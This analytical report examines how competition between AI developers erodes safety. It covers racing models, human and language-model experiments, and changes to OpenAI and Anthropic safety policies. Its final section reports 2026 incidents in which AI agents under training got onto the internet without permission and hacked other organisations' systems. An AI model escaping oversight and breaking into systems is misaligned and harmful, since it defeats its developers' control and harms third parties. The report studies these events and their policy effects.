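A company that causes a disaster may lose its customers, face lawsuits and close, which gives it a good reason to be careful. In the example, Alder would test if it expected an accident to cost it more than about $412 million, instead of $100 million. The third premise affects the result, because Alder would test if it had to pay for all $500 million of the harm.

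But Alder cannot pay more than it has. If the company is worth $200 million, its owners can lose at most that much, even in an accident that does $5 billion of damage. Testing would then save them $16 million on average, still less than the $33 million they would gain by skipping the tests and getting ahead of Birch. The threat of having to pay for damage has the least effect on companies with little to lose.

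The objection is stronger for loss of control, since *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing endangers the likely winner too. A developer who believed this would not want to win by being careless. However, developers estimate the risk differently, and the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead. The others may then decide that their caution no longer protects anyone.

Labs can race at the expense of safety for unselfish reasons. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told Conn that the only reason to do so is the belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to you, but an essay in TIME describes a different worry: if a careful lab pauses, the future might end up in the hands of a more reckless one. People who think this way may hurry because they believe it is better for everyone. They could care deeply about strangers and still cut a test short, because they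 think a rival would not have run it at all. Two labs could easily think this about each other.

So the argument can hold without the third premise. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would restrain Alder and Birch, but might do little to restrain a lab that believes it is saving the world from its competitor.

### Can the law make everyone careful?

The fourth premise may be false for two companies in the same country. The government could fine any company that releases an assistant without testing it. In the example, a fine of just over $25 million would be enough if inspectors caught every offender. If they caught only half, it would have to be just over $50 million. Neither company would fall behind by testing, because the other would have to test too, and both would make more money than if they had raced.

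Such a law requires someone to decide which tests are good enough. Drug regulators have long experience of judging trials, but a regulator faced with a new kind of AI system may have to rely on the developer to explain what could go wrong. A company could then pass the official tests and still neglect the tests that mattered. Laws that make companies pay damages avoid this difficulty, since a court can wait to see what goes wrong, but the company may not have enough money to pay.

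Rendall and colleagues accept that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but they point out that this is difficult beyond a state's borders. Suppose a third company, Cedar, sells a similar assistant from a country that requires no tests. Alder and Birch must still test theirs, and Cedar takes customers from both during the two months of testing. Their government could ban Cedar's assistant at home but could not protect their sales abroad. Alder and Birch were content with the law while it bound all their rivals, but they would now have a reason to ask for a weaker one.

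## Models and experiments on trading safety for speed

Alder and Birch had two options each, and their figures were invented. Researchers have studied the same trade-off in more general models, with any number of rivals, any level of safety and races that last many rounds. These models show whether corner-cutting follows from the premises, and what makes it better or worse. They can't show how dangerous AI development is, because nobody has measured most of the quantities that go into them. More recently, experimenters have put people and language models in the position of the racing companies.

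### How much safety a team gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the best-known model four years before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their warning, and they thank Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussing it with them. They assume that the first true AI will be very powerful and that careless work on it can end in disaster. The race has these rules:

- There are *n* teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
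- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

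The letter *e* stands for enmity, meaning how much worse off a team is if a rival wins safely than if it wins safely itself. At 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity here need not involve ill will. A company that would make $80 million by coming first, $20 million by coming second, and nothing after a disaster has an enmity of 0.75.

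The other important quantity is μ, which measures how much ability counts. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution, so ability usually decides the race when μ is 10, but the most reckless team will nearly always win when μ is 0.1.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so if they all choose the same safety *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*.

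Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* to it on average, and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The team gains ε × *se*/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team loses ε/*n*.

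The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody does better by changing only their own. Teams could reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 per cent. Adding teams raises the risk because a small cut in safety still increases a team's chance of winning by the same amount, but each team is less likely to win to begin with, so it has less to lose if its own AI is faulty.

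Cutting safety leaves both teams worse off. If both teams took complete care, each would have an even chance of winning a working AI, so the race would be worth 0.5 to each on average. At equilibrium, each still wins half the time, but the AI works only half the time, so the race is worth 0.25 to each.

A disaster in this model hurts every team equally and there are no outsiders to harm. The teams still accept an even chance of catastrophe, so the argument about corner-cutting can hold without its third premise, that part of the harm falls on other people. The argument does require enmity. If *e* falls to 0.5, teams in a two-team race take complete care, though a five-team race still carries a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims. A binding promise to share the winner's profits would also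 lower it. They see less hope of changing μ, which depends mostly on the technology, but research could favour approaches in which teams gain little from recklessness.

### Knowing who is ahead

Now suppose everyone knows every team's capability. The most capable team leads the second by Δ and, in this version, always wins. The leader must decide how much safety it can maintain and still win.

If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth less than *s* − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater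 than 1.

When *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages μ/(*n* + 1). For two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the risk of disaster is about 67 per cent. For five teams, the average lead is 1/6 and the risk is about 83 per cent. Both risks match the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, and both are higher than when the teams knew nothing.

In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

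| Teams and enmity | No team knows anything | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that does not know any team's capabilities, including its own, only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety slightly. When capabilities are public and two teams are nearly equal, the same small cut decides the race, so each keeps undercutting the other until there is almost no safety left. A team that is far ahead has less need to cut safety, but with two teams and μ = 1, the lead exceeds one half in only a quarter of races.

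Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Going from no knowledge to some does raise the risk, but the last two rows of the table show that further knowledge can lower it. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own, and they acknowledge such exceptions later in the paper. Private knowledge can also reverse the effect of adding teams. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats four others.

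The model also leaves out mistaken beliefs. Its teams may lack information, but they know exactly how many rivals they have and how capabilities are distributed. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, points out that a contestant who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability, which raises the risk, while one who learns that it is far behind may give up, which lowers it. The first effect appears in the 2013 model if two teams both wrongly believe that they are in a field of five. Each then chooses a safety of 1/5, and the risk is 80 per cent instead of the 50 per cent it would be if they knew the true number. The second effect cannot occur in that model, because taking part uses no resources and a team that is hopelessly behind has no reason to withdraw.

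These results complicate the case for openness between rivals. In an assurance game, inspections can give each side the confidence it lacks in the other. But their effect depends on whether they reveal how many tests a company has run or how good its next AI system is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, revealing capability is dangerous when rivals are close and hostile. They recognise that secrecy about capability also makes trust, and therefore agreements, harder to build. AI companies have mostly given up such secrecy anyway, at least about finished products, whose test scores appear in public rankings.

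### Better safety tools

If precautions slow a team down, better safety research is not an obvious solution, because teams react to it.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this, but their rules are easy to extend. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and both acquire a technique that prevents one disaster in five, whatever other precautions they take. A team at safety *s* now causes a disaster with probability 0.8(1 − *s*). Call the chance that its AI works *q*. Cutting safety by ε still gains the team ε × *q*, but it now loses only 0.8ε/2, or 0.4ε. The teams stop cutting when *q* is 0.4, so the technique raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 60 per cent.

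With the technique, dropping a precaution adds less risk, so the teams drop more of them. A technique that prevents one disaster in three raises the risk further, to 67 per cent, and both teams then drop every other precaution. Improving the technique beyond that point does reduce the risk, because the teams have no precautions left to drop. But it has to prevent more than half of all disasters before the teams are safer than they were without it.

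The effect depends on how hostile the rivals are. At an enmity of 0.25, two teams take complete care with or without the new technique. At 0.5, they take complete care without it, but with a technique that prevents one disaster in five, they take a 20 per cent risk. Better safety technology is therefore most likely to backfire when rivals care a great deal about who wins and the improvement is modest. It can backfire only if the teams can trade its benefits for speed.

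*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives hostility a similar role in a model of states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. The state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up, provided that the two are only moderately adversarial or that it is not very capable. Early use by a state that is still behind is therefore a danger mainly when the rivalry is bitter and that state is capable enough to gain from taking the risk.

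### A race in many rounds

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, but companies work on AI for years and can respond to their rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the race into *W* rounds. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize *B*, and players who finish together share it.

In each round a player chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs a little extra. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast (from here on, *s* stands for speed instead of safety), so an unsafe player needs only *W*/*s* rounds. But a player who is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it is unsafe only half the time, the probability is half as large. Players also earn a small income each round, but lose that round's income if someone discovers they have been unsafe.

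Han and colleagues used *evolutionary game theory*, in which members of a population tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something different, rather than working out their best choice. In this population of 100, some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

When the finish is near, the prize is so much larger than the income from each round that we can ignore that income. The table gives average earnings per round, in units of *B*/*W*, for two players who never change their choice. The last two columns are for *s* = 1.5.

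| Player's choice | Opponent's choice | Earnings | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − *p*)*s* | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 | 0.3 | 0.225 |

The factor *s* is there because an unsafe winner collects the same prize in fewer rounds. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is more than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

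*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safety spreads is another matter. Suppose a player meets safe and unsafe opponents equally often. Adding up the rows, safe play earns 1/2 over the two meetings and unsafe play earns (1 − *p*) × 3*s*/2. Unsafe play earns more if

*p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

In that case imitation is more likely to turn a safe population unsafe than an unsafe one safe. So between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), everyone would be better off if all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. For *s* = 1.5, this range is 0.33 to 0.78.

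Both of the games from the start of this report occur within that range. At *p* = 0.6, a player does best by being unsafe whatever the opponent does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.7 it is an assurance game, because being safe against a safe opponent earns 0.5 and being unsafe earns only 0.45. The game changes at *p* = 0.67. Unsafe play still spreads at *p* = 0.7 because a safe player gets nothing against an unsafe opponent, so a player would have to be more than about 82 per cent sure that its opponent will be safe before playing safe itself. Discovering that their technology is more dangerous than they had thought could therefore be enough to make developers willing to cooperate, but they could still fail to do so for lack of trust.

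### When regulation helps

Han and colleagues conclude that rules against unsafe development help only when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78. Above that range, rules change nothing because the danger is enough to make players careful. Below it, they find that rules do harm, because everyone earns more if everyone hurries. With more than two players, the middle range expands until the upper zone disappears, because one reckless player is enough to take the prize and a larger group is more likely to include one.

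If the end of the race is very distant, steady income matters more than the prize, and most players act safely without being told to. They can even be too careful. Han and colleagues find that when the risk of a setback is small, the group would earn more by going faster, and they recommend encouraging risk-taking or reducing monitoring.

Monitoring matters much less near the finish. The chance of being found out does not appear in either boundary, because a player who loses one round's income can still win a far larger prize. The same holds in the model if the offender also loses the income from every later round. To influence a short race, a regulator would have to put the prize itself at risk or slow the players down.

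The finding that regulation can do harm depends on two choices in the model. First, the model counts only the players' earnings and leaves out people outside the race whom a faulty system might hurt. Even when Han and colleagues let setbacks affect others, they divide the damage among the contestants. Second, they average earnings over the length of the race, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. At *p* = 0.3, two unsafe players can together expect only 70 per cent of the prize, but they get it in two thirds of the time, so they earn slightly more per round than two safe players would.

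That is a fair way to count if the prize is something like a medicine, which saves lives every month once it exists, or if the players can go straight on to another race. If the prize is worth the same whenever someone wins it, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero. Unsafe play would then spread against everyone's interest at any risk between 0 and 0.67, whatever the speed advantage, and there would be no range of risks where rules do harm. The advice to regulate lightly when risks are low therefore depends on how much society gains from having powerful AI a year or two sooner, which people disagree about.

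### People play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a version of this game for money. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the rest failed comprehension tests, timed out or were lost for other reasons. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

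Each participant ran an imaginary company and had one competitor. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

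The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by its group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table gives average earnings in a nine-round race for players who make the same choice every time.

| Player and opponent | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
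|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Judging by these figures, people in the 90 per cent group had a strong reason to choose Safe. But after the first round, they chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent in the group whose maximum risk was 60 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that the 90 per cent group would choose Safe more often. The results also did not support a second prediction, that people's attitudes to risk in a separate gambling task would influence how often they chose Unsafe.

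The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. The difference of about eight percentage points is just statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, the researchers recruited this group only after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The effect of the maximum risk is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

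The positive findings come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. In the clearest finding, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, controlling for the player's own last move and position. That fits the idea of a race to the bottom in which each side responds to the other's cuts in safety with its own. In the preregistered regression, which accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The smaller figure could be an underestimate, because copying within a pair would itself help make that pair's general level high or low.

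The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

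The rules of the game also encourage a losing player to be unsafe. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe for the rest of the race at no risk and earn 1.4 units more per round. A real company that is behind, however, can still cause an accident if it skips its tests.

The 90 per cent maximum may have frightened so few people because a player needs only one Unsafe move to finish half a step ahead of an opponent who always chooses Safe. Over nine rounds, that move carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent even in the most dangerous group, and the player ends up with about 99 units on average instead of 59. The sensible way to cheat in this game is therefore to do it once. That is not much like cutting corners on safety in a company, where a small shortcut rarely settles the whole contest.

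The main limitation of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is that every participant had a competitor. As they acknowledge, they varied the risk but kept the competition constant. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people behave within a race, but it doesn't show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe alone. Testing whether racing makes people less careful would require running the experiment again with a group that has no rival.

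### Language models play the race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small, cheap versions. The group included both researchers from the human experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from humans.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human figure. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The next table shows how often players chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The top row comes from Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of an evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to go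 with their experiment. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

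In the theory, players almost always choose Unsafe until the risk is very high, and almost never do after that. Neither people nor any of these five models behaved like that. Claude Opus 5, which is missing from the table, came closer, choosing Unsafe nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak and random experimentation frequent in their evolutionary model to match the human results at all. Ranges such as 0.33 to 0.78 come from the same kind of theory, so they should not be taken as precise thresholds for how people will act.

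Pham and colleagues found that people differed from one another far more than repeated runs of one language model did. A grouping program sorted the sequences of play into eleven types. All eleven occurred among the humans, but three types covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences. A model whose average matches the human one can therefore still be a poor stand-in for people in studies of AI races where language models play the companies.

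It is also unclear how well the seven language models understood the game, because the researchers tested this thoroughly only on a smaller model that was not among them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37 per cent of those that asked it to work out the current state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected earnings.

When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A language model's behaviour in this game therefore reflects what it is told about its role at least as much as the competition. Among people, attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

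Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which could have tested whether adding players makes a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and adding players also changed the payments and lengthened the prompt, so Pham and colleagues are right not to attribute the differences to group size.

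### What the models take for granted

All these games assume the second premise of the argument, that safety takes time. In the 2013 race, a team loses a point of score for every point of safety, and in the experiment, an Unsafe player moves 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one. If some precautions save as much time as they take, the games overstate the incentive to drop them, and we can't learn from the games what share of safety work this applies to.

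In the 2013 model, competition is also the only cause of carelessness. The only drawback of precautions is that they can make a team lose the race, so a team without rivals would take complete care, though a real monopolist might not. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how much safer AI development would be if the race ended.

These games leave out everyone but the players, which biases the results in both directions. No customers leave after an accident, no courts award damages, and the only form of regulation is the chance of being found out in Han and colleagues' game. Real developers face all of these pressures, so they may be more careful than the players. But the games also have no bystanders who could get hurt, so they understate the harm from a given amount of carelessness.

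The most doubtful assumption may be that the race has a finish line. In each game the race ends with a prize for the winner, and the losers cannot copy its work a few months later and take back part of the market. Where such copying is easy, second place is worth nearly as much as first, so enmity is low and competitors have little reason to cut corners. Han and colleagues add that AGI may require solving many separate problems, each with its own race, and that talk about how close AGI is could change how competitors behave. Players in their game know how far away the finish is, but AI companies have to guess.

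Players in these games also can't stop halfway because a test has turned up something alarming. In the 2013 model, safety is a single number that a team fixes before the race is decided, and in the experiment, people saw their risk percentage at every round. AI developers often learn what is wrong with a system late, when a rival may be close to a release, and then face the hard decision of whether to believe the warning. They also have to estimate the danger themselves, and the games don't show whether competition makes those estimates more optimistic.

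## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

Fernández Domingos and Han gave every player a competitor, so their study has no comparison without competition. The history of AI has the same gap, because nobody can rerun 2023 with only one developer. The evidence is therefore limited to what the companies did, what they published and what their staff told reporters.

A case is good evidence that competition eroded safety if it meets three conditions:

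- The company dropped or shortened a safety step.
- The company, or someone who was there, gave a rival as the reason.
- No other explanation fits better.

The second condition is the easiest to mistakenly think is met, because a company can blame a rival for something it wanted to do anyway. The record is also incomplete, because companies seldom announce that they have skipped a test, and the cases that become public tend to come from unhappy employees who contacted journalists.

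Restraint counts most when a company gives up time or money while its rivals carry on, and does so before an accident or a law leaves it little choice.

### Hurried launches, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within ten weeks Google and Microsoft had both announced chatbots of their own. Nico Grant and Karen Weise described the rush in the New York Times in April 2023. Two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the company from releasing its chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released it in March anyway and called it an experiment. At Microsoft, the executive Sam Schillace emailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run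 just because it started first.

This statement is the first premise of the argument about corner-cutting, written by someone who was acting on it. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February. Ten days later it limited conversations to five questions, because in longer ones the chatbot had threatened users and declared its love for a reporter. The harm was slight, nobody yet knew how much testing a chatbot needed, and some faults appear only in use. But that does not explain why Google overruled reviewers who had already found faults. Google accepted more risk than its reviewers thought wise, which is harder for outsiders to notice than a skipped review.

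In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees had complained that the safety team had only one week to test GPT-4o, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. It launched the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, which hints at rivalry but doesn't prove it.

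Cristina Criddle's April 2025 article in the Financial Times is stronger evidence. Her sources said OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months, and they blamed competitive pressure. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. One of them told her that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months in, so a team with one week would have missed them.

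OpenAI had another explanation. Four days after Criddle's article, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence" of releases. The Decoder noted how soon this followed the reports of shorter reviews. The explanation is partly convincing, because a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks, and a modest update to a familiar model needs less new testing than GPT-4 did. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was talking about dangers that took people two months to find. OpenAI's testing did get shorter, and people who were there blamed competition, but it is much less clear how much safety was lost as a result.

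### What the companies wrote about rivals

The Preparedness Framework sets out what OpenAI must do before it builds or releases a model that could help cause severe harm. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI added that it may "adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make one only if it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

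Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this clause. It refers openly to rivals, but it only permits OpenAI to lower its requirements, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has done so. OpenAI's promise about overall risk makes sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may not help him much more. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because two systems that their makers cannot correct are worse than one.

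The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. According to Fortune, this made testing for disinformation voluntary, when it had been required. OpenAI did drop a safety step, but the case fails the second condition because the reason it gave had nothing to do with rivals. It wanted the framework to cover only risks that met five criteria, including being measurable and being either instantaneous or irremediable, and it said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

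Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took that as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

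An appendix to the new policy lists what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. The first two promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce in one year what would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly nobody else is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
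| All competitors with such models can make a strong argument that theirs are safe | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close rival that is careless, the situation the 2018 warning was about. The first row resembles how the leading team behaves in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when every team's capability is public. That team takes only as much care as its lead allows. The second row matches the behaviour of a player in an assurance game, who is careful if the others are.

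Rivalry was not the only reason Anthropic gave. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed three difficulties with the old policy:

- Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

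The first of these has little to do with competition, but the third has more to do with it than it seems. An impossible standard is a problem because a company that waits to meet it falls behind its rivals. Without rivals, the company could wait until it was able to protect a dangerous model. The political climate also partly reflects competition, since Anthropic complains that governments had come to put AI competitiveness first.

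Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund examined the change for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they write that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, and Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. The company kept every safeguard it already had in place but gave up stronger ones it had promised for the future, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

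Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them, but now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. That could matter a great deal in an assurance game. Two companies following the old rule would start careful and stay careful, whereas under the new rule each would wait for the other to improve and neither would have to go first. Williams and Freund also worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. They still ended up more positive than they began, because Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would not keep.

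The old policy had another flaw, which bears on whether competition makes developers more optimistic about danger. It gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had reached a threshold, because the company would then have had to adopt expensive safeguards or even stop. Anthropic says it took the precaution anyway in doubtful cases. But any company that judges its own models would have this incentive, which grows stronger the more the company stands to lose by falling behind.

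Of the cases so far, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy most clearly gives rivals as the reason for a cut. But Anthropic cut only a promise, and did so in anticipation of a situation that it fears but says "has not yet arisen". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got out onto the internet without permission, and some of them broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies then did something that, according to the argument about racing, they should find very hard.

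On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training some unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

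OpenAI wrote that the pauses came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini adds that its new controls increase the computing needed for some parts of training by about 20 per cent on average. This could matter more in the long run than the two-week pause, because the pause happens once and takes up about 4 per cent of a year, while the extra computing is added to every training run that needs it.

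The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI acted only because of an accident. The company cited both the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the break-in and told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at the Critical level while it is still in development. So OpenAI was partly keeping an old promise when doing so had become difficult, and it did not use the clause about rivals to avoid it. That looks like real restraint, but the two reasons arose within weeks of each other, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough on its own.

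Anthropic's pause followed its own incidents more directly. It also put the company at less of a competitive disadvantage than pausing alone would have, because its main rival had just slowed down too. Anthropic stopped training only six months after deleting its promise to do so. The best evidence of its restraint may be its less conspicuous decision to move about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, three months before the incidents became public. That meant giving up whatever they would have built for customers, though some of the security work would also have protected Anthropic's own secrets.

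Nolan thinks the two companies had begun competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and another break-in would have looked bad to investors. More than 1,100 employees of the leading developers had also signed an open letter asking for a way to slow down. If reputation explains the pauses, competition can push companies towards caution as well as away from it, but mainly towards caution that investors and customers can see.

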